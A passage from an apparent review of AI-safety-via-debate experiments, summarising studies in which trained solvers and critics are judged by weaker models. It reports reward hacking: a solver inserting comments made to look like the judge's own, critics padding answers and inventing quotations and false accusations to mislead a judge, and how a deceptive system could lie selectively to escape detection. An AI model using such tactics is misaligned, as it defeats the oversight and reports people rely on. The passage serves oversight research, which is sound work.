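All these experiments used models as they were, or improved them only by selecting prompts or answers. The original proposal was to *train* systems through debate, which gives them far more opportunity to learn what a judge will believe. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on a reading task. AI judges answered more accurately when judging the trained debaters, but training advisers to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy.

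Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles on difficult mathematics problems. The *solver* wrote a solution, and the *critic* attacked it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. In a comparison without a critic, the judge saw only the solution.

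Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, both the judge and the solver stayed accurate for much longer.

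| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and it is less certain than reported because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

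The critic was rewarded only for defeating the solver, and it learned to look for fault even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

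Bluffing became common when the judge was weakened by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply nearly restored its accuracy to the level reached with the normal judge, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations. A designer could stop the invented quotations more directly by having software check quotations against the solution.

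In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, but it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded only for doing that. It could therefore recognise the truth but struggled to convince the judge of it. This is evidence against assuming that an honest debater will win once it knows the answer.

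Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another training experiment that used easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the problems, most of which the model could solve before training. A solver can evidently improve while the debate about its solutions gets worse, so developers should measure the solver's accuracy and the judge's accuracy separately.

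Whether the critic needs training is still unclear. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) without changing the models. The group generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then imitated training by selecting the samples the judge favoured. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the best critiques made no clear difference on average.

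Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary tests, where an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Selecting among samples and training put different amounts of pressure on the solver. Selection finds the most convincing solution to one problem, but training can also teach the solver a trick that works on many problems, such as imitating the judge. An untrained critic may be good enough against selected solutions but not against a trained solver.

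Arcadia Alignment's critic models also show how an honest debater can lose credibility. The group turned off the models' private reasoning to save money. The critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted them. Private reasoning before each turn should therefore help honest critics in particular.

### What these tests miss

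Developers train most models to be truthful, so a model that argues for a falsehood because an experimenter told it to may be a poor stand-in for one that chooses to deceive. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to keep to a consistent general position, because the two might otherwise have drifted towards the same view in different words. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debaters were less persuasive when they argued against their beliefs, although judges rated those arguments as better in quality. If models argue less persuasively for claims they reject, tests with assigned sides will make honesty look stronger than it would be against a system that had learned to lie well.

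Kenton and colleagues came closer to a realistic test by instructing the solver to give wrong answers and then training it as before. The solver learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers were easier to defend, and it reached about its usual accuracy. But when they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. They call this a mild test because an instruction is easier to override than a learned habit of deception.

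A deceptive system could also choose when to lie, and the honest side's average win rate does not show how much the system would gain by doing so. Suppose the honest side wins 85 per cent of debates on 1,000 questions. It might have an 85 per cent chance on each question, or it might always win on 850 and always lose on 150. In the second case, a liar who can recognise the 150 questions could lie only on those and never lose. Repeating each debate ten times would distinguish the two cases. If the chance were 85 per cent on every question, the honest side would win all ten debates on about 20 per cent of the questions, compared with 85 per cent in the second case. Researchers should therefore publish results for each question. Arcadia Alignment looked at single questions and found some on which a better critic made a significant difference, although it made none on average.

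No published experiment appears to have tested doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate or the protocol of Li and colleagues with language models. Li and colleagues describe the earlier experiments only as inspired by the theory. In those experiments, the judge usually decides about a whole answer after a short exchange, whereas the proofs depend on narrowing the dispute to one small claim. This difference mattered in the mathematics experiment, because a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who had found the flaw might still have to solve the problem before giving a verdict. A direct test would have to let debaters split their claims into smaller ones, and measure how often honest debaters can find a stable argument and how often judges are wrong about the final small claim.
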